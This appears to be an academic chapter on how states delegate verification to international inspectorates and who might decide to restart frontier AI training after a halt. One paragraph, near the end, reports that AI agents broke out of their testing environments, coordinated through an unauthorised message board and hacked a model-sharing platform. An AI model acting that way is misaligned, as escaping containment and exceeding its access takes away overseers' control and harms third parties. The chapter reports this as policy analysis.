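UN members must register their treaties with the organisation, which publishes them in the United Nations Treaty Series. Koremenos (2009) explains in *The Continent of International Law* how she sampled the more than 50,000 agreements in the series' online collection. She listed the agreements under eight subject headings, such as "Investment", "Human rights" and "Disarmament", put each list in random order and worked through it. She excluded, for example, agreements that only arranged further negotiations and those too vague for anyone to observe whether a state had complied.

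At least two trained coders then separately answered more than 500 questions about each text. On average they disagreed on about 4 per cent of the quantitative questions. Earlier researchers had mostly counted international organisations, so they could not measure how often states cooperated without setting one up.

States delegated something in almost half of the agreements examined in Koremenos's *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (2008). They most often delegated dispute settlement, frequently to an existing arbitration tribunal or international court. Delegation was more common when the parties were numerous and dissimilar, and when they had reasons to cheat or could not predict how the agreement would turn out. It was no less common when a superpower had signed. This last result is difficult for realists to explain, but the delegation clauses that superpowers sign may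 concern nothing vital to them.

The 2009 paper uses a larger sample of 145 agreements. It records how many agreements give procedural rights or duties to anyone other than the member states, but does not give a rate of delegation for each subject. The table shows the results for the 142 agreements with data on this point. The last column is calculated from Koremenos's figures.

| Subject | Number of agreements | Give a role to anyone other than member states | Give a role to an existing international organisation |
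|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 69 | 38% | 32% |
| Environment | 25 | 44% | 44% |
| Human rights | 23 | 74% | 74% |
| Security | 25 | 28% | 28% |

Security agreements gave a role to an international organisation least often, as the sovereignty-cost view predicts, but the gap was small. Seven of the 25 security agreements did so (28 per cent), compared with 32 per cent of economic agreements. One more security agreement would have made the shares equal.

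The figure for human rights is harder to explain. Bradley and Kelley expect sovereignty costs to be especially high when a delegation affects a state's relations with its own citizens, and human rights treaties deal almost entirely with those relations. Yet nearly three quarters of these treaties give an international organisation a role. Perhaps most of these roles are too weak to worry governments. Koremenos offers another explanation, that states design treaties around the problem they face. Her coders judged that uncertainty about what other governments were doing was a problem in 52 per cent of the human rights agreements and only 8 per cent of the security agreements.

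Koremenos's argument implies that states should use outside monitors more in disarmament, where hidden cheating is the main fear, than in the rest of security. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) reports this pattern. International organisations formally take part in monitoring in 63 per cent of disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. "Security" is therefore too broad a category for predicting whether states will let outsiders check on them. Formal provisions for punishment appear in almost half of the economic and human rights agreements, but in a much lower share of security agreements.

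Koremenos also asked whether states hand disputes to third parties more often when an agreement leaves more unsettled. She measured how complete each agreement was from its length, its precision, its annexes, its references to other treaties and the simplicity of the problem it dealt with. When she added these up, completeness had practically no correlation with delegating disputes to arbitrators or courts (−0.03). When she used factor analysis, which weights the components by how far they vary together, the correlation was −0.45. The second result fits the idea that a vague condition such as "until training is safe" needs somebody to interpret it, but it is not strong evidence because it depends on how the components are combined.

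### How much the delegated powers amount to

Guzman and Landsidle accept that states often delegate, under a broad definition, but deny that they delegate much authority. They point out that none of the nearly 100 agreements in Koremenos's 2008 data gave a third party the power to make new rules. In seven, the member states could make new rules together, possibly only if all of them agreed. A monitoring body may need only the authority to gather and report data. Where a treaty lets a committee decide by majority, the data do not show whether the committee decides on sanctions or on the deadline for members' reports.

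Guzman and Landsidle also examine the organisations that American critics most often accuse of taking power from states. Two thirds of the members of the International Labour Organization can amend its constitution, provided that five of ten major industrial states agree, so in theory they could give the organisation power over members that voted no. Guzman and Landsidle could not think of any international organisation that had ever seized power in this way, and they expect that the dissenters would simply leave. Amending the articles of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires three fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes, but certain matters, including the right to withdraw, need every member's consent. The World Trade Organization's rules allow majority voting, but by 2008 its members had never tried to use it.

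Guzman and Landsidle admit that they cannot prove that no example exists, since they may have missed one. Their standard is also demanding, since a body counts only if it can bind states by itself.

A later dataset measures who takes the final decision. In *From Scoring to Aggregation*, Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) scored 76 organisations for each year from 1950 to 2010 on six kinds of decision, such as admitting members, suspending them and setting the budget. For each kind, they scored how far bodies independent of governments could make proposals, take the final decision and settle disputes. An organisation's delegation score, from 0 to 1, is the average of these scores.

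Among the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975 to 2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35. An organisation's delegation score would rise by about as much if it replaced temporary arbitrators with a permanent tribunal that private parties can use and that can authorise retaliation. Independent staff could still mostly only make proposals. Hooghe and colleagues found only two organisations whose secretariat took the final decision on anything. One was the Commonwealth, whose secretariat has decided since 2004 whether members have met their financial obligations.

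The other was the European Coal and Steel Community, whose High Authority decided the budget and some policies from 1952 to 1967. The case has some bearing on security because France proposed the Community in 1950 partly to make another war with Germany materially impossible, by ending the two countries' separate control of their coal and steel. Former enemies thus gave independent officials power over industries they would need for war. But West Germany was still under occupation when the negotiations began, and it gained equal standing with its neighbours by joining. Neither the United States nor China would be in that position when agreeing to halt AI training.

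The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, is among the organisations that pool the most. Two thirds of its Board of Governors and of its General Conference can suspend a member. Hooghe and Marks found that organisations with many members tend to both delegate and pool more, while those that deal with many subjects tend to delegate more and pool less. An organisation created for a halt would have many members and a single task, so by this pattern its members would be more likely to vote on a restart than to leave it to the staff.

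### What the scores miss

The scores are less useful for comparing security with other fields. In the 2014 data, NATO and the Southern African Customs Union both have a delegation score of 0.28 and a pooling score of 0. Their scores can match because the method measures how decisions are made and gives no weight to what they are about. Bradley and Kelley warn that ignoring differences between types of authority can lead to misleading generalisations.

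*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) avoids part of this problem by scoring only arms control. It covers 19 European agreements, or groups of similar agreements, since 1918, and gives each up to nine points for features such as independent staff, on-site inspection by the managing body and the involvement of outside states. The INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, scores 0.25, as does the 1990 treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other conventional forces in Europe. The naval treaties that the great powers signed between the world wars score zero.

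Several of the high scores are for agreements in which victors or outside powers imposed inspection on others. The peace treaties after the First World War get 6, the settlements with the defeated states after the Second World War get 6.5, and the 1999 agreement that ended the fighting in Kosovo gets 7. The agreements on Georgia in 2008 and eastern Ukraine in 2015 also score 6.5. Russia was closely involved in both, but the monitors worked in Georgia and Ukraine, not in Russia. Great powers have evidently been much readier to delegate the inspection of other countries than of themselves.

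Lippert expected agreements with more delegation to succeed more often, but found only a weak correlation overall. The presence of outside states and of international organisations was more strongly associated with success. Nineteen cases are too few to separate the effect of an inspectorate from the circumstances in which states agree to have one.

States can also check each other closely when the delegation score is low. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors kept watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna in Utah. The two governments destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. They inspected each other without giving authority to anyone else, which is one reason a count of delegation understates how much intrusion rivals will accept.

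Readers can learn little from treaty texts about how authority grows after states sign. In 1991 inspectors in Iraq discovered a secret nuclear programme that the IAEA had missed for years. The IAEA's Board then let the agency take environmental samples and use satellite images and intelligence from governments. The Board approved some of these changes under inspection agreements that states had already signed. The agency scored 15.8 points in 1958, 19.6 in 1970 and an average of 27.6 between 1998 and 2007 on an index that adds up an organisation's powers, staff, budget and independence.

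These yearly scores allow a test of both realism and institutionalism. Realists think strong states create organisations for their own ends, so the agency's score should have risen and fallen with American and Soviet power. But the agency gained authority as the American share of world power declined. Institutionalists think governments build organisations to solve common problems, so the score should have risen with the danger that nuclear weapons would spread. But the number of states with nuclear weapons or weapons programmes made no clear difference to the score.

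The same test on the IMF had mixed results, since the fund gained resources as the American economy grew. Neither test is strong evidence. Over fifty years the United States' share of world power gradually fell while the agency's score rose, and two such trends will be correlated whether or not one affects the other. Many realists would also say that their theory concerns who makes the final decision, and an index that rises with staff size does not measure that.

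Every count also leaves out the agreements governments never signed, including any that failed because one side insisted on a powerful inspectorate. A random sample gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same weight as an investment treaty between France and Mauritius. We have to look at how particular inspectorates work to find out what states let inspectors decide when the stakes are high.

### Iran and the IAEA's Board

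If the IAEA's inspectors find that a state has broken its inspection agreement, the Director General passes their report to the 35-member Board. The Board then decides whether the state is in non-compliance and, if so, reports it to the UN Security Council.

In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a comprehensive report on Iran, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. The agency had concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites. This finding did not by itself change Iran's obligations.

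On 12 June, the Board declared Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost twenty years. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven abstained and two did not vote. The Board deferred reporting Iran to the Security Council.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and other targets the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel had prepared the operation for months, so the vote is unlikely to have caused it, but Iranian officials accused the agency of clearing the way. Grossi said during the war that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and its inspectors left the country two days later. Inspectors can therefore lose access because of a decision that others made, based only partly on the inspectors'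 report.

The Board can take a long time to act on a finding. In November 2003 the agency reported that Iran had failed for many years to declare nuclear material and activities. Britain, France and Germany were then negotiating with Iran, and the Board did not declare non-compliance until September 2005. In 2004 the staff also reported that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not declare non-compliance. The quantities were tiny and South Korea's government cooperated, which were good reasons to treat it more gently, but weighing them was a political judgment that the staff did not make.

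China and Russia could not veto the 2025 resolution, because the Board decides most questions by a simple majority. So governments do pool some security decisions without giving the great powers a veto. They can do this for two reasons. First, action against the offending state would normally have to come from the Security Council, where the veto applies. Second, the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts its five recognised nuclear powers from having to put all their nuclear material under inspection, so the Board is very unlikely to pass judgment on their weapons. A halt on frontier training could not exempt the leading powers in this way.

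The staff do have one power that makes governments uneasy. The Director General can ask for a special inspection at a place the state has not declared. Hans Blix, then the Director General, asked North Korea for access to two such sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board declared it in non-compliance on 1 April, and the Security Council responded with a resolution urging North Korea to reconsider. The agency had the right to ask and the support of other governments, but nobody could make North Korea open the sites without threatening much more than a resolution.

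### Inspections that go ahead unless states stop them

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a stronger starting position. When one member demands a challenge inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Stopping an inspection therefore takes 31 of the Council's 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The Council may stop an inspection only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

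Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, by contrast, an on-site inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's own Executive Council. That number was a compromise, as China had wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes.

Whether an inspection goes ahead by default can matter more than the size of the majority needed to approve or block it. Suppose a council of 51 splits evenly, with 17 members for an inspection, 17 against and 17 abstaining. Under the test ban rule, the inspection does not take place because it needs 30 votes and has only 17. Under the chemical weapons rule, it goes ahead because opponents need 39 votes to stop it and have only 17.

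The test ban treaty changes the default once an inspection has begun. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval, and they may then continue unless a majority of the Council votes to stop them. Negotiators seem to have worried more about an inspection starting than about it being completed.

The test-ban treaty leaves the final judgment about the nature of any event to states, so the organisation's staff are not supposed to say whether an explosion was nuclear. Stations around the world record vibrations in the ground, low-frequency sound and radioactive particles, and a data centre in Vienna processes the records and sends them to governments. When North Korea tested its largest bomb in September 2017, the head of the organisation's secretariat announced an "unusual seismic event", and governments called it a nuclear test.

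These inspection rules remain largely untested. Twenty-five years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, no member had requested a challenge inspection. The test ban treaty has never come into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

### When inspectors may name the culprit

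For most of its history, the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, could establish that chemical weapons had been used but not by whom. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team from the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun. In late 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed resolutions to extend the team's work.

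Other governments then took the matter to the OPCW's conference of member states, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's own staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The measure needed two thirds of the votes cast, or 71. Russia objected that the decision gave the organisation a task that belonged to the Security Council.

In April 2020 the staff's new investigation team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. The team added it had no authority to make a final finding of non-compliance. A year later the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote in the organisation.

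This is one of the clearest cases of states letting inspectors say more about security, and they did it against the wishes of a great power. It supports the claim that governments turn to experts when they need a judgment that others will believe. It also shows why a government might fear delegation, since Russia had joined an organisation whose staff could not name culprits, and the staff later gained that power. Even so, the staff could only make a more serious finding, and the penalty, which was fairly mild, still depended on a vote by governments.

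None of these inspectorates has to say when a prohibition should end, because the treaties ban nuclear tests and chemical weapons permanently. UN sanctions are a better guide to that question, since the Security Council has twice imposed restrictions on a country, sent inspectors to check its weapons programmes and set out in advance how the restrictions would end.

### Iraq and Resolution 687

The Security Council stopped almost all trade with Iraq after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In April 1991, after the war that drove Iraq out, the Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. A new UN Special Commission would supervise this, with the IAEA responsible for the nuclear part.

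The ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end once the Council had approved a fund to compensate Iraq's victims and had agreed that Iraq had completed all the required disarmament. The Council would consider the inspectors' reports but make this decision itself. Because the ban continued until the Council acted, any permanent member could keep it in place by refusing to agree that Iraq had disarmed.

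In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions on Iraq should end if it met its obligations on weapons. That October the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq still had the physical means to make a useful amount of material for bombs. Russia proposed in 1998 that the Security Council close the nuclear part of the case, but the United States and Britain opposed it. The Special Commission still had unanswered questions about chemical and biological weapons, so the United States did not need Albright's argument to justify keeping sanctions. But if the Iraqi government believed her, it had less reason to answer those questions.

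In 1999 the Council tried to give the inspectors' reports more weight. In Resolution 1284 it said it intended to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time if the heads of both inspectorates reported that Iraq had cooperated fully for 120 days. Iraq refused the offer. The Council had already allowed Iraq to sell oil for food and medicine under UN supervision, but the export ban lasted until May 2003, after the United States and its allies had overthrown the Iraqi government. American-led investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

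For much of those 12 years, the ban therefore stayed in force even though most of the weapons that had justified it were gone. The inspectors' work was better than many people believed at the time, but a good finding had no effect without the Council's agreement. Under the same wording, a permanent member could prolong a halt on frontier training for reasons unrelated to safety. The comparison is imperfect because the United States lost little by restricting Iraqi trade but would lose a great deal by restricting its own AI companies.

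### Iran and Resolution 2231

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement on its nuclear programme with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Security Council unanimously endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which also set out how the Council's earlier sanctions would end.

1. The agreement listed the steps that Iran had to take to reduce its nuclear programme.
2. The IAEA would check these steps. Once it had verified them all, the Director General would send a report to the Board and the Security Council confirming this.
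3. When the Council received the report, the sanctions in seven earlier resolutions would end, and a smaller set of restrictions would take their place. No further vote was necessary.
4. If a participant in the agreement later notified the Council of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted.

The report arrived on 16 January 2016, and the sanctions ended that day. This is the closest precedent for a panel whose finding would lift a training limit, because a report by a technical agency changed what every UN member had to do. Hooghe and colleagues give automatic rules of this kind a pooling score of 0.5, midway between full national control and majority rule, because the rules bind everyone, including member states. Using such a rule for nuclear sanctions was much bolder than using one against members that fail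 to pay their dues, as some organisations do.

### Why governments accepted an automatic step

Inspectors could check the required steps by counting and measuring. Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It also had to reduce its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and fill the core of its reactor at Arak with concrete. Governments had already decided these steps were enough, so the agency only had to confirm that Iran had taken them. Even a government that distrusted the agency's staff therefore had little to fear from their discretion.

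Governments separately handled the more contentious question of whether Iran had once worked on a bomb, which the agency had investigated for years. In December 2015 the Director General reported that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and some activities afterwards. The Board, not the staff, then decided to close the matter, about a month before the sanctions ended. The automatic step therefore did not depend on anyone's judgment about Iran's intentions.

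The power to restore sanctions was probably the most important reassurance. Under the fourth step, France, for example, could notify the Council of a breach and then veto any resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia and China thus gave up in advance their ability to protect Iran with a veto. Once the agency had reported, no single permanent member could keep the sanctions on Iran in place, as one could with Iraq, but any permanent member still in the agreement could bring them back.

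The agreement also lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year by American officials' estimates. Other governments would probably still have had time to respond if the agency had been wrong or Iran had cheated later. They could not have recovered everything, because Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars in frozen assets. The restrictions applied to Iran, so the permanent members were not trusting the agency with limits on their own weapons.

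In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the power to restore the sanctions. A resolution to keep them lifted received four of the nine votes it needed on 19 September, so nobody had to use a veto, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise it. The United States had tried something similar in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, and 13 of the Council's 15 members objected that it was no longer a participant. A legal power to reverse a decision is therefore worth less if important states can dispute who holds it or whether it was used properly.

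Resolution 2231 also let the agency bring forward the end of restrictions on Iran, but not delay it. Some of the restrictions that remained after January 2016, including those on missile technology, were due to end in October 2023, or earlier if the agency reached what it calls the broader conclusion. This is a finding that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use. The agency never reached it for Iran, and the restrictions still ended on the fixed date. A training halt designed the same way would expire on a set date even if no panel had ever found training safe.

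Both kinds of automatic ending would be riskier in a halt. Without a formula for safe training, the panel would have to make the kind of judgment that governments did not let the agency's staff make in 2015. The 30 days needed to restore sanctions would be too long if a company could finish a large training run in a week.

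## Whether governments would treat restarting frontier training as a security matter

The record of the arms inspectors is a good guide to a restart only if governments would treat frontier training as a security matter, as they do centrifuges and nerve gas. They might instead treat it like a new airliner, which engineers test and a civil regulator approves. Frontier training could fit either category, because a model that a company trains to write software for banks may also be good at breaking into banks' computer systems.

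### How an issue becomes a security matter

In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security matter when leaders present it as an existential threat and their audience accepts this. They called this securitization. The threat can be to a state, a nation or anything else people think must survive, and the leaders claim that normal procedures are too slow to deal with it. An audience that agrees will accept steps it would otherwise resist, such as secrecy or rule by decree. If the audience is unconvinced, the leaders have made only a "securitizing move", and the issue stays in ordinary politics.

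Health ministries handle most disease outbreaks routinely. But in 2020 many governments declared Covid-19 an emergency, and most people accepted stay-at-home orders that they would have thought outrageous a year earlier. In securitization theory, that acceptance matters more than the number of deaths. Securitization can work even if the threat isn't real, and a real threat may never be securitized.

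A halt on frontier training would probably require securitization. Governments would be forbidding some of the world's most valuable companies to do their main work, and they could hardly do so without telling the public that the danger was extreme. A restart would then be what Buzan and colleagues call desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary politics. They generally favoured this because emergency powers escape scrutiny, but leaders who declare an emergency usually expect to decide when it is over.

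Whether governments treat a restart as a security matter depends largely on which threat their leaders have named. If leaders fear that a model will escape human control, AI safety specialists are best placed to judge whether the danger has passed. But leaders who fear that a rival will get the most capable models first will turn to defence and intelligence officials, because a safety report doesn't cover that risk. A government could agree to a halt because it fears losing control of a model, then hesitate to end it because it fears a rival will get ahead.

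However, an existential threat does not necessarily become the defence ministry's responsibility. Buzan and colleagues noticed that environmental problems have a scientific agenda, on which researchers assess the threat, and a political one, on which governments decide what to do. Attempts to present the environment as a security issue had mostly led to ordinary politics, with ministries and treaties such as the ozone treaty.

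Thierry Balzacq argued that the theory needs a fuller account of the audience, and Didier Bigo argued that officials often create security matters through routine work, without any dramatic speech. Bigo's point fits AI well, because American officials added advanced chips to export-control lists in 2022, before most voters had thought about the dangers of AI.

### Who may judge a claim of national security

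Some treaties let a state decide for itself whether its security interests release it from an obligation. Lawyers call such a clause a self-judging exception. The most disputed example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty whose terms are now part of the WTO's rules. The article lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials or military supplies, or if the state takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

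Lawyers disagree about how much the words "which it considers" cover in the GATT's security exception. The United States says they cover the whole clause, so that only the state invoking it can judge whether it applies. The International Court of Justice gave this reading some support in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The treaty in that case allowed "necessary" measures but didn't say that the state itself decides what is necessary. The court held that it could therefore judge necessity, and contrasted the treaty's wording with the GATT's.

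A WTO dispute panel first ruled on the clause in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods in transit through Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that the panel could not review a security measure, and the United States, a third party in the case, agreed. The panel rejected this argument and held that panels can determine whether a war or emergency exists. If one does, the state may define its own essential security interests and decide what is necessary to protect them, but it must act in good faith and its measures must have some plausible connection to those interests. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency.

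The United States lost on the same clause in December 2022. In 2018 it had imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, arguing that cheap imports were weakening industries its military needed. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained to the WTO. The panels found that the world's excess capacity in steel was not an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings, repeating a position it said it had held for more than 70 years, that the WTO cannot review national security. In January 2023 it appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear cases because the United States had blocked appointments to it. The Trump administration had imposed the tariffs and the Biden administration defended the right to do so, so more than one president has held this view.

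If a halt agreement let each party resume training when it considered this necessary for its essential security, the American reading would allow any party to restart whenever it liked. Under the 2019 panel's approach, a tribunal could ask whether there was an emergency, but this might not restrain anyone for long, because the panel's definition of an emergency included "heightened tension or crisis". A government worried about a rival's AI programme could probably point to both.

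Article XXI also lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. A similar clause in a halt agreement could do as much damage as a right to restart, because a government could keep its test results from the experts, leaving them with nothing to base a finding on.

### The case that a restart is a security decision

The American government already describes the most capable models in military terms. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes US treasury secretary Scott Bessent on the agreement the two presidents reached in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement, but also that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If officials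 believe this, they will see the decision about when American companies may train again as a matter of national defence.

The United States also indirectly restricts frontier training in China. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced that Chinese buyers could get with a licence. The Commerce Department tightened the rules that week to cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. If an expert panel raised the training threshold, American officials would have to decide whether to relax these controls too. They are unlikely to let the panel make that decision, because the controls are meant to slow China down and a restart could widen one country's lead even if every model were safe.

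Some of the evidence would also be secret. Testers must know how to build a nuclear weapon to test whether a model can help someone build one, and governments do not share that knowledge. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has tested Anthropic's models for this danger in a classified setting. A panel with Chinese members could not see the results, so it would have to rely on the American government's account of one of the worst risks or leave that risk out of its finding.

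### The case that a restart is a technical decision

Private companies train nearly all frontier models and sell them mainly to civilian customers, so economic ministries also have a stake in AI policy. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an economic official at the State Department, urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" while rejecting a global framework for governing it, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). A government can therefore regard AI as an economic matter and still refuse to let outsiders make decisions about it.

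Training computation is easy to express as a number, so a threshold should suit technical regulators. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The European Commission can change the number, and independent scientists can alert it to dangerous models. In January 2025 the Biden administration used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models' parameters companies would need a licence to export. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Engineers would count the operations in the same way for both thresholds, but the European one is part of a product safety law and the American one was part of a security rule. Security officials can therefore keep the decision even when a measurable limit makes inspection easier.

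Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test models for dangerous abilities, as do non-profit groups such as METR. A resumption panel could borrow their staff and methods, so governments would not have to build the expertise from scratch.

Civil aviation shows what technical control could look like. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states write common safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, and national regulators apply them. The convention does not cover military aircraft. Regulators have also had to end a halt on flights, in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, China's regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the American regulator followed two days later. Boeing changed the software that had forced down the noses of both planes that crashed. The American regulator let the aircraft fly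 again in November 2020, and the European regulator did so in January 2021. The Chinese regulator approved the changes in December 2021.

Civilian engineers and officials handled this restart without needing a vote by a council of governments. Each regulator made its own decision, rather than an international expert body deciding for all of them. China's came a year after the American one, during a trade dispute that led some observers to suspect bargaining. The separate decisions did little harm because a country can keep an aircraft it distrusts out of its airspace, but it has no comparable protection from a dangerous model that another country trains.

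### New names, exclusions and a non-military panel

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, assigned it to test for national security risks and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

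The British and American AI institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, and their new mandates are closer to those of security agencies. But the British institute still belongs to the science and technology department, and the American one to a standards agency inside the Commerce Department, rather than to defence ministries. The change of wording has no parallel in China, because *anquan* means both safety and security. A Chinese official who proposes talks on *anquan* does not have to say which one they mean.

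The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which European and other governments negotiated, opened for signature in September 2024 and preserves states' freedom of action in three ways. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It excludes national defence altogether. It also generally does not cover research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier training run would often fall under this last exclusion even if no government mentioned security. The negotiators may have included it simply to protect research, so it is not evidence that they saw training as a military matter.

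The UN General Assembly also tried to keep science apart from defence. In August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and limited its mandate to the non-military domain. The panel may summarise evidence but not prescribe policy. The United States still objected, and was one of two countries to vote against appointing the members in February 2026, while 117 voted in favour. Diplomats discuss military AI in other forums. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) records that Shen spoke at one such UN meeting in June.

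The division did not last long. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel described in September how OpenAI's agents, programs that act without asking a person at each step, had broken out of their testing environments in July. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They were not weapons, so the panel had kept to its mandate, but within weeks its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, briefed the Security Council on the incident.

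### An order against release

The most direct evidence of how the American government treats a frontier model comes from 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its two most advanced models offline. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had said it imposed no licensing requirement. An October analysis in Lawfare, an American legal publication, nevertheless called the result a licensing system in practice.

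The US government relied on a security law and acted without consulting any international body. It also lifted the restriction on its own 19 days later. If it treated the end of a training halt the same way, the Commerce Department or the White House would decide, and an expert panel could only advise.

But the order concerned the release of finished models, not training, so Anthropic could continue to train new ones while the two were offline. The case may also reflect a quarrel with one company. Roytburg (2026) notes in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that President Trump singled out its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a post about the government's powers over AI companies.

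China's rules also apply mainly at release. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. Both leading governments have claimed the power to decide who may use a model, but neither has yet required companies to get permission to train one. They would need new powers to enforce a halt on training, and we cannot tell from their existing powers which ministry would get the new ones.

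### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The Security Council had debated AI before. Its meeting of 24 September 2025 was held under the agenda item on maintaining international peace and security (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). China's Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the meeting that countries urgently needed a consensus on global AI governance (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). At the end of that year, four Council members led by Slovenia issued a joint statement on the subject (Stimson Center, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*).

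France called another meeting for 23 September 2026. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in computer attacks, biology and chemistry, which would bring it within the Council's remit. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the atom and said that "the international community must now regulate AI".

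Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who represented the United States, disagreed. He said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it through a new global structure. He also warned that dialogue on AI, in the Council or elsewhere, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke mostly about access and rivalry. He said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, urged countries to promote open-source models and warned against technology blocs that force others to take sides. He accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". None of this was an objection to international bodies, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. A UN framework could still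 leave the final decision with the Security Council, where China has a veto.

In Buzan and colleagues' terms, France made a securitizing move and the United States rejected it. The heads of two American companies had supported much of the French case. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could endanger humanity, and asked for ways to verify what models can do. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore such warnings. But the audience that had to accept them included the American president, who had called the existential threat a "hoax" earlier that month.

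### The call by some twenty states

Leaders of about 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement that same week, as the General Assembly's debate began. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that they wanted binding safety measures for advanced AI. The United States and China did not join the statement.

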